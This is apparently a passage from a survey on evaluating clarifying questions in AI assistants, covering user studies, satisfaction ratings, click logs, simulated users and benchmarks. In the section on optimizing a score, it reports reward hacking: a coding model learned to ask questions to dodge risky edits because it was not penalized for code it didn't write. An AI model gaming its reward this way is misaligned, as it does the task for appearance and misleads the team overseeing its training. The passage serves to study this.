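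In the last ten recordings, those who had judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. Their average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 while the AI went from mostly right to always wrong. This is another reason not to use trust ratings to judge whether people notice errors. The last ten recordings also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, so confusion over the mismatch may have caused some of the mistakes. The participants had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this made them doubt themselves instead of the AI.

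Having a second person check the answer isn't a reliable way to catch errors either. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. The procedure was more accurate overall than giving one person the AI's advice, mostly because the second person often sided with the AI when it was right. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who stuck to their own first judgment. The procedure needed a second person in 22–49% of cases.

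To test a remedy, an evaluator can add a third group to a study like Zheng and colleagues', in which the assistant asks clarifying questions and then prompts people to check one requirement. The evaluator should again measure acceptance rates for both correct and faulty answers, because a prompt that increases rejections of both equally has made people more cautious without making them better at telling the two apart. The evaluator should also vary which requirement the prompt mentions, since people may check that one and neglect the others.

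The remedy takes time on every answer but helps only when the answer is faulty. Suppose a prompt takes 15 seconds, 5% of answers are faulty, and the prompt raises the share of errors people catch by 20 percentage points. Over 100 answers, people would spend 25 minutes on prompts and catch one more error. That would be too much time for dinner reservations but might be worthwhile for bank transfers, so an assistant should probably save such prompts for answers where a mistake would be serious.

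## Reading satisfaction ratings and usage logs

A company can ask customers how satisfied they are and log what they do, though it can hardly plant errors in answers they depend on. Ratings and logs cost little to collect and come from real tasks, but they are easy to misread. For example, a traveller who books a hotel without checking its pet policy may still give the assistant five stars.

### What changes a satisfaction score

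A satisfaction score records how someone felt about an exchange when they rated it. It can show that questions seemed irrelevant or made people feel understood, which measures of time and accuracy would miss. But people often don't know yet whether the answer was right, so their ratings can't show that. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, satisfaction rose while people accepted more faulty answers.

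Satisfaction scores depend partly on who gives them. The user knows what they wanted, while an outside annotator reading the conversation has to guess. But an annotator can apply the same standard to hundreds of conversations and may notice things the user can't. For example, a doctor might recognize bad advice that a patient liked.

Ratings also depend on when users are asked for them. A traveller who rates the assistant as soon as the hotel list appears is judging how promising the list looks. After the stay, they also know whether the hotel accepted the dog, but fewer people will reply, and some will blame the assistant for a noisy street.

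The evaluator also has to choose whether to ask people about the clarifying questions or the whole task, and whether to have them rate one assistant alone or compare two. A side-by-side comparison can reveal small differences, including some that nobody would notice in ordinary use.

### A health assistant that asks for context

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) used both separate ratings and side-by-side comparisons, and the two gave different results. They began with three rounds of interviews in which 33 people tried assistants on their own health questions.

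In the first round, 10 people with unexplained symptoms compared an assistant that answered immediately and then asked questions with one that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight preferred to wait for the answer, and one compared the experience to talking to a doctor.

The second round compared an assistant trained to seek context with the model it was based on, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The trained assistant wrote long answers, with questions in the middle or at the end. Only 1 of 10 people answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others didn't think they were necessary. One called them "rhetorical questions to consider". Six people still preferred this assistant, while three preferred the baseline. A preference for an assistant that asks questions therefore doesn't show that people answer them. The questions may instead have helped by giving people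 ideas about what to ask next.

In the third round, 12 people tried two layouts, one with everything in a single column and one with the answer in a side panel. Six preferred the side panel and four the single column. Sayres and colleagues chose the side panel for the final assistant so that long answers wouldn't bury the questions.

In the main experiment, 130 people used both the final assistant and the baseline, in random order, for at least three minutes each. They rated each one after using it and compared the two at the end.

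| | Rated separately | Compared side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | context-seeking better | context-seeking better |
| Relevance of the questions | context-seeking better | context-seeking better |
| Tailoring to the person's situation | context-seeking better | context-seeking better |
| Understanding of the person's goal | context-seeking better | context-seeking better |
| Efficiency | context-seeking better | neutral |
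| Ease of use | no significant difference | neutral |
| Which assistant to use next time | not asked | neutral |

The paper's list of contributions includes efficiency among the points on which people significantly preferred the context-seeking assistant. The separate ratings support this, but the direct comparison doesn't. Conversations with the context-seeking assistant averaged 4.51 turns, compared with 3.69 for the baseline, and people may have given the extra length more weight when comparing the two conversations.

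People found the context-seeking assistant more helpful but were not clearly more inclined to choose it again, and the second result matters more to a company deciding which assistant to offer. Two groups with opposite preferences could also produce the neutral average on future use. When people asked what was causing their symptoms, conversations with the context-seeking assistant were longer (4.96 turns against 3.29). For other health questions they were shorter, though not significantly (3.43 against 4.44). Reporting preferences separately for the two kinds of question would show whether the assistant suits one kind better.

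One of the four clear wins, on the relevance of questions, was almost guaranteed because the baseline asked nothing in 90% of its first replies. The baseline also used the single-column layout, so the side panel may account for some of the higher ratings. The turn counts come only from people who chose to share their conversations, 119 for one assistant and 112 for the other. Sayres and colleagues told participants not to act on the information and did not measure health outcomes, so the ratings can't show whether anybody made a better decision.

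### Good and bad questions in sequence

People usually rate a whole session, which may contain both good and bad questions. In the web search experiment with 89 people, Zou and colleagues varied the order of the questions. After each task, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and rated helpfulness as positive, neutral or negative.

| Questions during the session | Satisfaction | Positive on helpfulness | Negative on helpfulness |
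|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 50% |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 72% | 12% |
| Only bad ones | 3.00 | 22% | 70% |
| A bad one, later another bad one | 2.97 | 48% | 47% |
| A bad one, later a good one | 3.04 | 56% | 40% |
| A good one, later a bad one | 3.28 | 64% | 27% |
| A good one, later another good one | 3.33 | 65% | 27% |

The last four rows overlap, because a session with several questions can fit more than one pattern. They suggest that a bad question does more harm when it comes first. Zou and colleagues think a poor first impression may be the reason. A good question afterwards seems to undo only part of the harm.

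These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of ratings across sessions, which was about 1. Zou and colleagues report no significance tests for the differences. A study would need about 170 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.32-point gap between good questions and no questions, and this experiment had 241 in total.

The satisfaction and helpfulness ratings also conflict. Sessions with at least two bad questions scored lower on satisfaction than sessions without questions, but almost twice as many people rated their helpfulness positively. People may have appreciated the suggestions but disliked the extra work, since they ran about six searches in these sessions and fewer than two in sessions without questions. An evaluator who used only one of these ratings could have concluded that bad questions are better or worse than none, depending on the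 rating.

### When annotators and searchers disagree

Much of the evidence on which questions people like comes from a panel that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, showed above some of its results. The panel contained one clarifying question and two to five clickable answers. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) analysed 74.6 million displays of this panel and measured engagement, the share of displays that received a click.

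*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses quality labels to study panels from the same search engine. Annotators who had not made the searches assigned the labels, which the paper describes as measuring user satisfaction. The ranking of question templates by these labels is roughly the reverse of the ranking by clicks. The two percentages in each row come from separate sets of labels.

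| Question | Clicks | Labelled "good" in the first set | Labelled "good" in the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What would you like to know about ...?" | low | 94% | 75% |
| "Which ... do you mean?" | lowest | 100% | 50% |
| "Who are you shopping for?" | high | 57% | not included |
| "What are you trying to do?" | highest | 0% | 100% |

The last row goes from 0% in one set to 100% in the other, so the labels probably cover very few examples of that question. The ranking by clicks also doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because Bing asked different questions about different searches. Someone searching for a birthday present may be more likely to click on any panel than someone looking up a city.

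The two studies also seem to disagree about which searches benefit. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that clarification is especially useful for short, ambiguous searches. In Zamani and colleagues' data, the clarification panel received more clicks on longer searches, and fewer than half as many on ambiguous searches as on searches about a clear topic with several aspects. Zamani and colleagues suggest that most people who type an ambiguous search want its most common meaning, which the top results already cover. If so, they ignore the panel because they don't need it, but an annotator judging whether it covers the possible meanings would still rate it highly.

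Comparing ratings with clicks directly requires both for the same panels. For *MIMICS-Duo*, Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to rate the panels from 306 searches for which Bing had shown at least three different panels. The ratings did not correlate with the clicks. Workers rated about three quarters of the panels good or very good at every level of engagement, including the lowest.

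The workers' ratings matched clicks somewhat better when the workers saw all the panels for a search side by side. Their favourite was then also the most-clicked panel for 38% of searches, compared with 31% expected by chance. When they rated panels one at a time, the figure was 27%, which is no better than chance. These percentages exclude searches with a tie for first place.

A later paper by the same team, *Online and Offline Evaluation in Search Clarification*, reports that annotators' labels do help to identify the panel people click most, especially when Bing had shown the panels many times, which made the click rates more reliable. Part of the earlier disagreement may have been noise in the clicks.

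### Why a click isn't a benefit

A click shows that somebody noticed the question and expected answering it to be worth the effort. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, people clicked on 26% of the bad questions, 66% of the mediocre ones and 63% of the good ones, so clicks helped distinguish bad questions from the rest, but not mediocre questions from good ones.

A click rate is hard to interpret without knowing which clicks it counts. Zou and colleagues report that engagement with bad questions rose from 28% to 48% when the interface showed a question after every search. But people clicked on only 76 of the 297 bad questions in the whole experiment, so the 48% probably includes clicks on other questions in the same sessions.

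Layout affects clicks as well. Zamani and colleagues compared panels that differed only in the order of two neighbouring answers. In panels with two answers, an answer got more clicks on the left than on the right in 56% of cases. Wider buttons also attracted more clicks. Evaluators who want to learn which answers people prefer should randomize the order and keep the buttons the same size.

Zamani and colleagues tried to measure benefit more directly by tracking dissatisfaction. They counted people as dissatisfied if they left a result soon after opening it or quickly repeated the search in similar words. Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used the panel than across Bing as a whole. Zamani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully representative, because Bing shows no panel for many searches. People also chose whether to use the panel, and those who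 did may have been more patient or had easier searches.

Randomly showing or withholding the panel would solve this problem, but the evaluator would have to compare everyone in the two groups, not just those who clicked. That dilutes the effect. Suppose half of all searches succeed without the panel, 5% of people click on it, and clicking raises their chance of success by 10 percentage points. The panel then raises overall success by only half a point. With the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the required number of people in each group is:

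n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.005² ≈ 157,000

If everyone answered the question and gained the same 10 points, about 390 people per group would be enough. A large search engine can run the bigger test, but a small company probably can't, so clicks are a tempting substitute.

### Signals from products in use

Other signals in the logs are just as ambiguous:

| What the person does | Favourable explanation | Unfavourable explanation | How to tell them apart |
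|---|---|---|---|
| skips the question | the default suits them | the question is irrelevant or too hard | check whether they correct the result |
| leaves | they have what they need | they have given up | ask a random sample the next day |
| rephrases the request | the question gave them a better idea | the assistant misunderstood | compare the two versions |
| undoes the result | they are trying out options | the result is wrong | see what they do next |
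| comes back | they found the assistant useful | the problem is still there | check whether the task is new |

*Interactive Question Clarification in Dialogue via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a live test of a system that showed people six possible meanings when their question was ambiguous. The researchers recorded how often people chose one and how often the system transferred them to a human agent. Transfers are closer to what the company and its customers care about, but they could also fall because more people gave up. Counting how many people contact the company again within a week would help distinguish those who gave up from those who got an answer.

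Abandonment is particularly hard to study because the person leaves no explanation. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions*, had language models annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations for failures, including ones the user never complained about. Such annotation can find a wrong answer that the user silently accepted. But when a conversation stops after a clarifying question, researchers can't tell from the transcript whether the question annoyed the person or they left for an unrelated reason. Randomly withholding some clarifying questions would show whether asking them makes people more likely to leave.

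Signals that arrive later can be more informative. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding tool Cursor tracks whether its model's edits remain in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. An edit that is still there after a week is stronger evidence that the model helped than one the user has just accepted, although it may also remain because nobody has looked at it.

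### How often people say too little

Logs can also indicate how often clarifying questions might be useful. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University analysed 249,834 conversations between people and Claude on its website in April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the categories, Claude sorted the conversations into them, and the researchers saw only the totals.

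Friction, defined as anything that slows a user's progress towards their goal, occurred in 49.7% of conversations. In 18.8% of those, the cause was that the user had said too little. In another 42.0%, the user had said too little and the model had also misread the request. Together, these two groups make up about 30% of all conversations.

This figure doesn't measure the share of conversations that a clarifying question would have improved. Claude classified each conversation after seeing all of it, so a request may have looked incomplete only because the user added something later. The assistant might also have worked out some of the missing details without asking. The definition of friction includes "clarification loops", so an assistant that asked more questions could score worse even if each question prevented a mistake.

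Some of the friction was useful. Shao and colleagues had Claude judge whether it was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, refinement or learning, or whether it led only to confusion and delay. Claude rated it productive in 62% of cases where users corrected a misunderstanding directly or supplied missing material, and in 67% of cases where they asked questions to check for a misunderstanding.

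Users corrected or supplied something in half of the conversations with friction and reworded their request in 22%. An evaluator who counted only reworded requests would therefore miss most attempts to recover. Users started again within the same chat in 0.8% of these conversations, but the analysis couldn't detect people who opened a new chat or left.

The accuracy of the categories is also uncertain. For each one, the researchers compared Claude's labels with their own on ten conversations from a public dataset. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until the labels matched on all ten. Because those conversations guided the revisions, the final match is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Anthropic (2026), which ran the analysis for the researchers, acknowledges that some questions that worked well on the public data produced misleading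 categories on real Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read those conversations, for privacy reasons.

### Novelty and dropout

Participants in Sayres and colleagues' main experiment used each assistant only once. People may find an assistant that asks about their symptoms attentive at first but tedious after repeated use, or they may get better at answering and come to like it more. To find out, an evaluator can keep people in randomly assigned groups for several weeks, start some of them a month later than others, and plot ratings by the number of weeks since each person started. If the late starters' ratings also begin high and then fall, novelty is a more likely cause than an update that changed the assistant for everyone.

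Ratings can also rise because dissatisfied people leave, as may have happened in the five-day study of developers. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant that asks questions. Sixty would rate it 4 out of 5 and 40 would rate it 2, for an average of 3.2. If half of the dissatisfied people stop using it, the average among the remaining 80 rises to 3.5, although nobody has changed their mind. The average also rises if dissatisfied people keep using the assistant but ignore the request for a rating.

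Evaluators can calculate how much the missing ratings could change the average. If the 20 people who left would all have given the lowest rating, the average for everyone who started would be 3.0. If they would all have given the highest, it would be 3.8. Suppose a direct-answer assistant kept all its users and averaged 3.4. That falls within the range, so the ratings alone wouldn't show which assistant people liked better. Contacting even a few of the people who left would narrow the range, as long as they were chosen at random.

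### When a team optimizes the score

A measure that works well for observing an assistant can stop working once a team trains the assistant to score well on it. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on signals from people using it, and part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

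Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1 point and a question scores 0. On a task where the model succeeds 40% of the time, editing averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so asking a question scores better, even if the request is clear and the user's answer changes nothing. The number of questions would then rise with task difficulty rather than with the amount of missing information.

Jackson and colleagues say that without intervention the rate of editing falls steeply. They noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. A team that looked only at the reward would have seen what looked like an improvement.

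Optimizing for clicks carries a similar risk. Zou and colleagues trained a model to predict when to show a clarifying question, so that it wouldn't disturb people with bad ones. It was right 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for always or never showing a question. But they counted a question as worth showing if somebody had clicked on it. People in their experiment clicked on mediocre questions as often as good ones, so such a model may learn to show both.

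Clicks can still be useful for training if the team checks the results another way. Zamani and colleagues trained a model to choose between panels, using mainly clicks and a small number of human labels. Its choices received 92% more clicks than those of an earlier method. Annotators also rated the search results that people would see after clicking on an answer, and the share rated as good rose from 75% to 82%. These ratings are better evidence that the panels improved, because a panel can get more clicks just by being more tempting.

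A team that trains an assistant on satisfaction ratings needs a similar check, because a question can make people feel understood without changing the answer they get. The team could regularly have someone check whether a random sample of finished tasks met the users' requirements, and keep those judgments out of the training. It should also track how often the assistant asks questions when the request already contains the information it needs.

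## Using simulated users in place of people

Ratings and logs come from products that people already use. Before a release, or when they want to compare many versions of an assistant, developers mostly test with simulated users. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of questioning method and answer format on 100 tasks, five times each. With people, those 5,000 conversations would have taken more than 800 hours at ten minutes each. Developers can also reuse the same simulated user after every change to the assistant, because the simulated user doesn't remember earlier conversations.

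### How a simulated user works

To simulate the Portland traveller, a developer gives a language model a hidden goal (a room in Portland, Maine, under $180, that accepts a dog) and a persona, such as a retired teacher who writes short messages. The developer also sets rules for the simulated user, such as to mention the dog only if the assistant asks about pets and to end the conversation once it has a booking. The assistant starts with only the opening message, "hotel in Portland next weekend". Afterwards a judge, usually another language model, compares the transcript or the booking with the hidden goal.

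A simulated user's goal can also come from a real session. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) extracted each person's aims, constraints, preferences and manner from their conversation with an agent and the files it produced. The simulated user opens with the person's original message but has to react to a different agent's work, so no transcript contains the correct replies.

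The rules a simulated user follows limit what a test can detect. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, the simulated customer ends the conversation only when it has reached its goal. As *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out, this customer can't decline, so the test can't show whether questions drive people away. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) uses six personas because earlier tests of clarification mostly assumed cooperative users. The added variety helps, but the personas are the designers' guesses until someone compares them with real people.

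### Telling the agent that its user is busy

Three benchmarks from 2026 try to account for the burden that clarifying questions place on users. In each, the burden is an instruction or a number that the designers chose, and no person experienced it.

*LHAW*, whose tasks Gulati and colleagues used to study timing, added a note to the agent's instructions about how busy its user was but kept the simulated user the same. The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 300 runs with each note and measured how many more of a task's checkpoints the model passed when it could ask questions.

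| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoints, percentage points | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 | 0.09 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

The agent asked the busy user fewer than half as many questions as the waiting user, and its gain was about a third smaller. This shows that the agent can follow an instruction about interruptions, but not whether 124 questions was the right number for a busy person.

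The last column divides the gain by the total number of questions, which hides how quickly the benefit of each extra question falls. The version without a note led to 62 more questions than the busy user and a further gain of 6.6 points, or 0.11 per extra question. The waiting user led to another 80 questions and a further 2.3 points, or 0.03 per extra question. An evaluator deciding whether an agent should ask more questions needs the gain per extra question rather than the average.

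The published figure also depends on the number of runs. Doubling the runs of every task would double the number of questions but leave the gain the same, so the gain per question would halve. Dividing by the average number of questions per run avoids this problem. Without a note, the agent asked 0.62 questions per run, so it gained about 38 points per question.

An agent can score well on gain per question by rarely asking. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the study (0.24 for task success), but it asked in only 18% of runs and its success rate rose by 4.8 points, or about four tasks out of 85. GPT-5.2's success rate rose by 6.5 points, but its gain per question was 0.04. Small gains like these may also be noise. On the code repair tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 7 points higher on checkpoints when it could ask questions, although it never asked one.

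An agent can also improve its figure by packing several questions into one, which was the most common fault a judge model found. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't measured how much the interaction burdens the user.

### Penalizing needless and missed questions

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, use 300 programming and database tasks, most of which have three to five "blockers", meaning information that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent can put questions to a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if one matches. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The score combines two rates:

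precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is about 15%.

On the database tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 91% of tasks with full information and on 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. The software tasks were harder:

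| Software tasks | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Newer models have since replaced all four. Claude completed the most software tasks but had the lowest Ask-F1. Its lead in completed tasks is small enough to be chance, but the formula alone can produce such a reversal. Suppose a task has four blockers. An agent that resolves three of them with three questions scores 86%. An agent that resolves all four but also asks two needless questions scores 80%. The tasks are designed so that an agent can't pass with a blocker unresolved, so the first agent fails and still gets the higher score.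 Most people would probably rather dismiss two irrelevant questions than receive a program that doesn't work.

Trinh and colleagues used different numbers when they trained a model to ask questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that matched a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and at the end received the share of blockers it had found. With four blockers, finding one more was worth 0.55 points, which is more than the penalty for five needless questions. They chose these numbers to encourage the model to explore, which is a sensible aim in training. But the penalty for a needless question differs greatly between their score and their training reward, and neither penalty is based on measurements of a person's time.

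### Counting silent assumptions

Ge and colleagues built their benchmark, OR-Clarify, from requests for optimization models, such as one that plans delivery routes. They hid 178 facts across 100 requests, for example whether vehicles must return to the depot. The simulated user answers the question it is asked and volunteers nothing else. After the conversation, a judge gives credit for a fact only if the agent asked about it or explicitly checked an assumption about it. If the agent treats an unconfirmed value as settled, rather than listing it as unresolved, the judge records a silent assumption.

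The benchmark reports the cost of asking as the number of turns and questions. If one message contains three questions, it counts three, so an agent can't lower its question count by bundling them. These are some of the results with DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Questioning method | Runs that recovered every important fact | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, basic | 47% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
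| Open questions, adapted from the ORPilot interview system | 58% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Multiple choice, basic | 51% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice, InterOPT | 68% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

InterOPT, the researchers' own method, keeps a list of unresolved gaps and bases its questions on them. It recovered the most but asked roughly ten questions. Compared with the basic method in the same format, it gained about 2 percentage points per extra question, while the interview method gained nearly 7.

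Measuring the time people spend answering could reverse this result. At the invented times used earlier, 5 seconds for a multiple-choice question and 40 for an open one, InterOPT's extra questions take about 38 seconds and the interview's take about 67. InterOPT would then take less of the person's time and recover more. We would have to time people to find out which method is less work for them.

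The simulated user also answers the tenth question as readily as the first, whereas some people in Zou and colleagues' product search got tired of answering and stopped. Like AskBench's stripped questions, every request in OR-Clarify is missing something, so OR-Clarify doesn't count needless questions about complete requests.

### How simulated users differ from people

In *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran ten published studies of assistants with generated participants. GPT-4o played both the assistant and the participants, who had ages, occupations, personality scores and daily schedules. The researchers had GPT-4o summarize the original and simulated findings, and measured how similar the summaries were in meaning. The average was 0.88, where 1 means identical. This score is hard to interpret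 without knowing how high a wrong answer would score, because two summaries that answer the same question can be similar even if they reach opposite conclusions.

One of the original studies put smart speakers in homes for three weeks and had them start conversations. At most hours of the day, the simulated householders answered a larger share of these prompts than the real ones did. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the model tends to answer whatever it is asked, and that the daily schedules it generates may not match real ones. A developer who used this simulation to decide when an assistant should ask questions would probably have overestimated how often people would answer.

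The largest comparison of simulated and real users in an agent test is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In it, 451 people played the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. These are the figures for GPT-4o as the customer:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
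|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers can make an agent look more capable than it is. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person typed only a name and a postcode, had trouble identifying the account, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, replied in full sentences and finished in three. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the human customers but did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

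Simulated users can also rate agents too highly. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people did, it overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's range, and the agent's overall performance by 18%. But it rated task success slightly lower than people did, so subtracting the same amount from every rating wouldn't correct the bias.

The size of the gap depends on the test. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also used τ-bench and found that simulated and real customers wrote messages of similar length. But 39% of the simulated customers' messages used polite wording, against 20% of the real customers', and 19% asked the agent something, against 10%. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests assistants in virtual worlds, simulated users averaged 7.4 words per utterance and people 5.9. But the simulated users spoke about 40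 times as often, so simulated users can be similar to people in message length and still differ in how often they interrupt or respond.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the choice of simulator changes the result. The same agent succeeded on 67% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and on 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

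They then chose 18 tasks on which simulated success ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, for an average of 50%. With American participants the agent averaged 45%, but the results differed more at particular levels of simulated success. The agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of this difference comes from choosing tasks by their simulated results. An agent that fails a task five times out of five in simulation may succeed on the sixth, so even a second round of simulation would have produced less extreme results.

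Results also differed between groups in ways the average did not show. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation matched results for the second group less closely. The researchers blamed the agent alone for 49% of failed conversations in simulation and 24% of those with people. Failures with people more often came from something the person said or left out, which is the kind of problem a clarifying question should solve.

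### What a simulation can and can't estimate

These differences matter more for some measures than for others.

| What to measure | Is simulation suitable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information recovered, redundant questions, wasted steps | Yes, if the rules on what the user reveals are strict | They depend mainly on the agent, and the evaluator knows the hidden goal |
| Willingness to answer, patience, "I don't know", answer length | Only after calibration on people | The designers' rules or the model's habits determine them |
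| Felt effort, stress, trust | No | The simulated user does no work for which it could report a cost |

Even the first row needs careful interpretation, because an agent will seem to recover more if the simulated user volunteers facts or, like AskBench's patient with the ECG, knows too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research in which simulated searchers and pupils show this "curse of knowledge". Redundant questions are the safest measure, because the evaluator can compare each question with the information already in the request.

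The survey in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study asked how much time and effort it took to answer the agent's clarifying questions. A language model can fill in this survey, but it would be predicting what a customer might say, whereas a person who chooses "low" is reporting their own experience. The model's predictions could become accurate if it learned from enough human ratings, but the evidence about effort would then come from the people who gave those ratings. A simulated user's acceptance of a faulty answer is equally poor evidence about human vigilance, since one sentence in the simulated user's instructions can change whether it accepts the answer.

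A simulated user can pass a published test of realism and still have faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early or approving broken work. Four sets of measures, each based on an earlier study, detected six, five, six and none of the ten. Some overall scores were higher for the simulated users that approved broken work. The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten, but they had also designed the faults.

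### Calibrating on a small group of people

An evaluator can check a simulation against people without having people do every task. We propose the following procedure for an assistant that plans trips.

First, 100 people each plan a trip and receive three clarifying questions: a yes-or-no question, a multiple-choice question and an open one. They can answer, skip, say "I don't know" or leave. The software records each response and how long it takes. If 15% skip a given type of question, the 95% confidence interval for the skip rate runs from about 8% to 22%. Some participants need to receive many more than three questions so that the study can measure when people lose patience.

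The evaluator then builds these rates into the simulation. Before each reply, the software randomly selects whether the simulated user answers, skips or leaves, and the language model only writes the words. This is probably more reliable than telling the model to be impatient. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, its politeness became closer to that of people. But it became too uncertain, didn't show more emotion, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues had some success with a narrower instruction to be less polite.

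Simulated users can also be models trained on real users' messages. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a model trained this way matched people's message lengths and typing errors better than role-playing models did. But such training does not guarantee a better simulator. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' comparison, four specialized models did worse than most general ones.

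Next, the evaluator tests the adjusted simulation on different people and tasks. Suppose it covers 1,000 tasks. The evaluator picks 100 at random and has two people do each one, the first with an assistant that asks questions and the second with the direct-answer baseline. The simulated estimate can then be corrected:

corrected benefit = simulated benefit on all tasks + (human benefit − simulated benefit on the shared tasks)

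For example, questions might raise success by 20 percentage points in the full simulation. On the tasks given to both simulated users and people, they might raise it by 18 points with simulated users and 9 with people. The corrected benefit would then be 20 + (9 − 18) = 11 points.

The size of the human sample limits how precise the correction can be. Suppose the benefit varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 70 points for people and 40 for simulated users, and the correlation between the two is 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected benefit then runs from about −2 to 24 points. The 200 people alone would give an estimate of 9 points, with an interval from about −5 to 23, so adding 1,000 simulated tasks makes the estimate only slightly more precise. If the correlation were below about 0.3, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the estimate from people alone.

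Simulation is therefore more useful for narrowing twenty asking policies down to two or three than for estimating how much the best one helps people. To check that it narrows them well, the evaluator can have people try one policy that did well in simulation, one that did badly and one in between. If the three policies rank differently with people, the simulation isn't yet reliable enough for choosing between policies.

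The human sample should include people who write briefly, use another dialect or are new to such assistants, with enough people in each group to report its results separately. The evaluator should repeat the check whenever the model playing the user changes or the assistant starts asking a new kind of question. Rates measured on three short questions are weak evidence of how people would respond to a ten-question interview.

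## Combining benefits and costs in one judgement

An evaluator may find that an assistant's questions improve the result, take 20 seconds to answer and lead people to miss more errors. Someone then has to decide whether the assistant should ask. Using decision theory, they would estimate how good each possible outcome of asking and of not asking would be, weight each estimate by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the higher average, called its expected utility.

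### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this approach to LookOut, a program that scanned email for signs of a meeting. LookOut could open the calendar and draft an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability p that the user wanted the service.

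Without the option of asking, there are four outcomes, because LookOut either acts or doesn't and the user either wants the appointment or doesn't:

expected utility of acting = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

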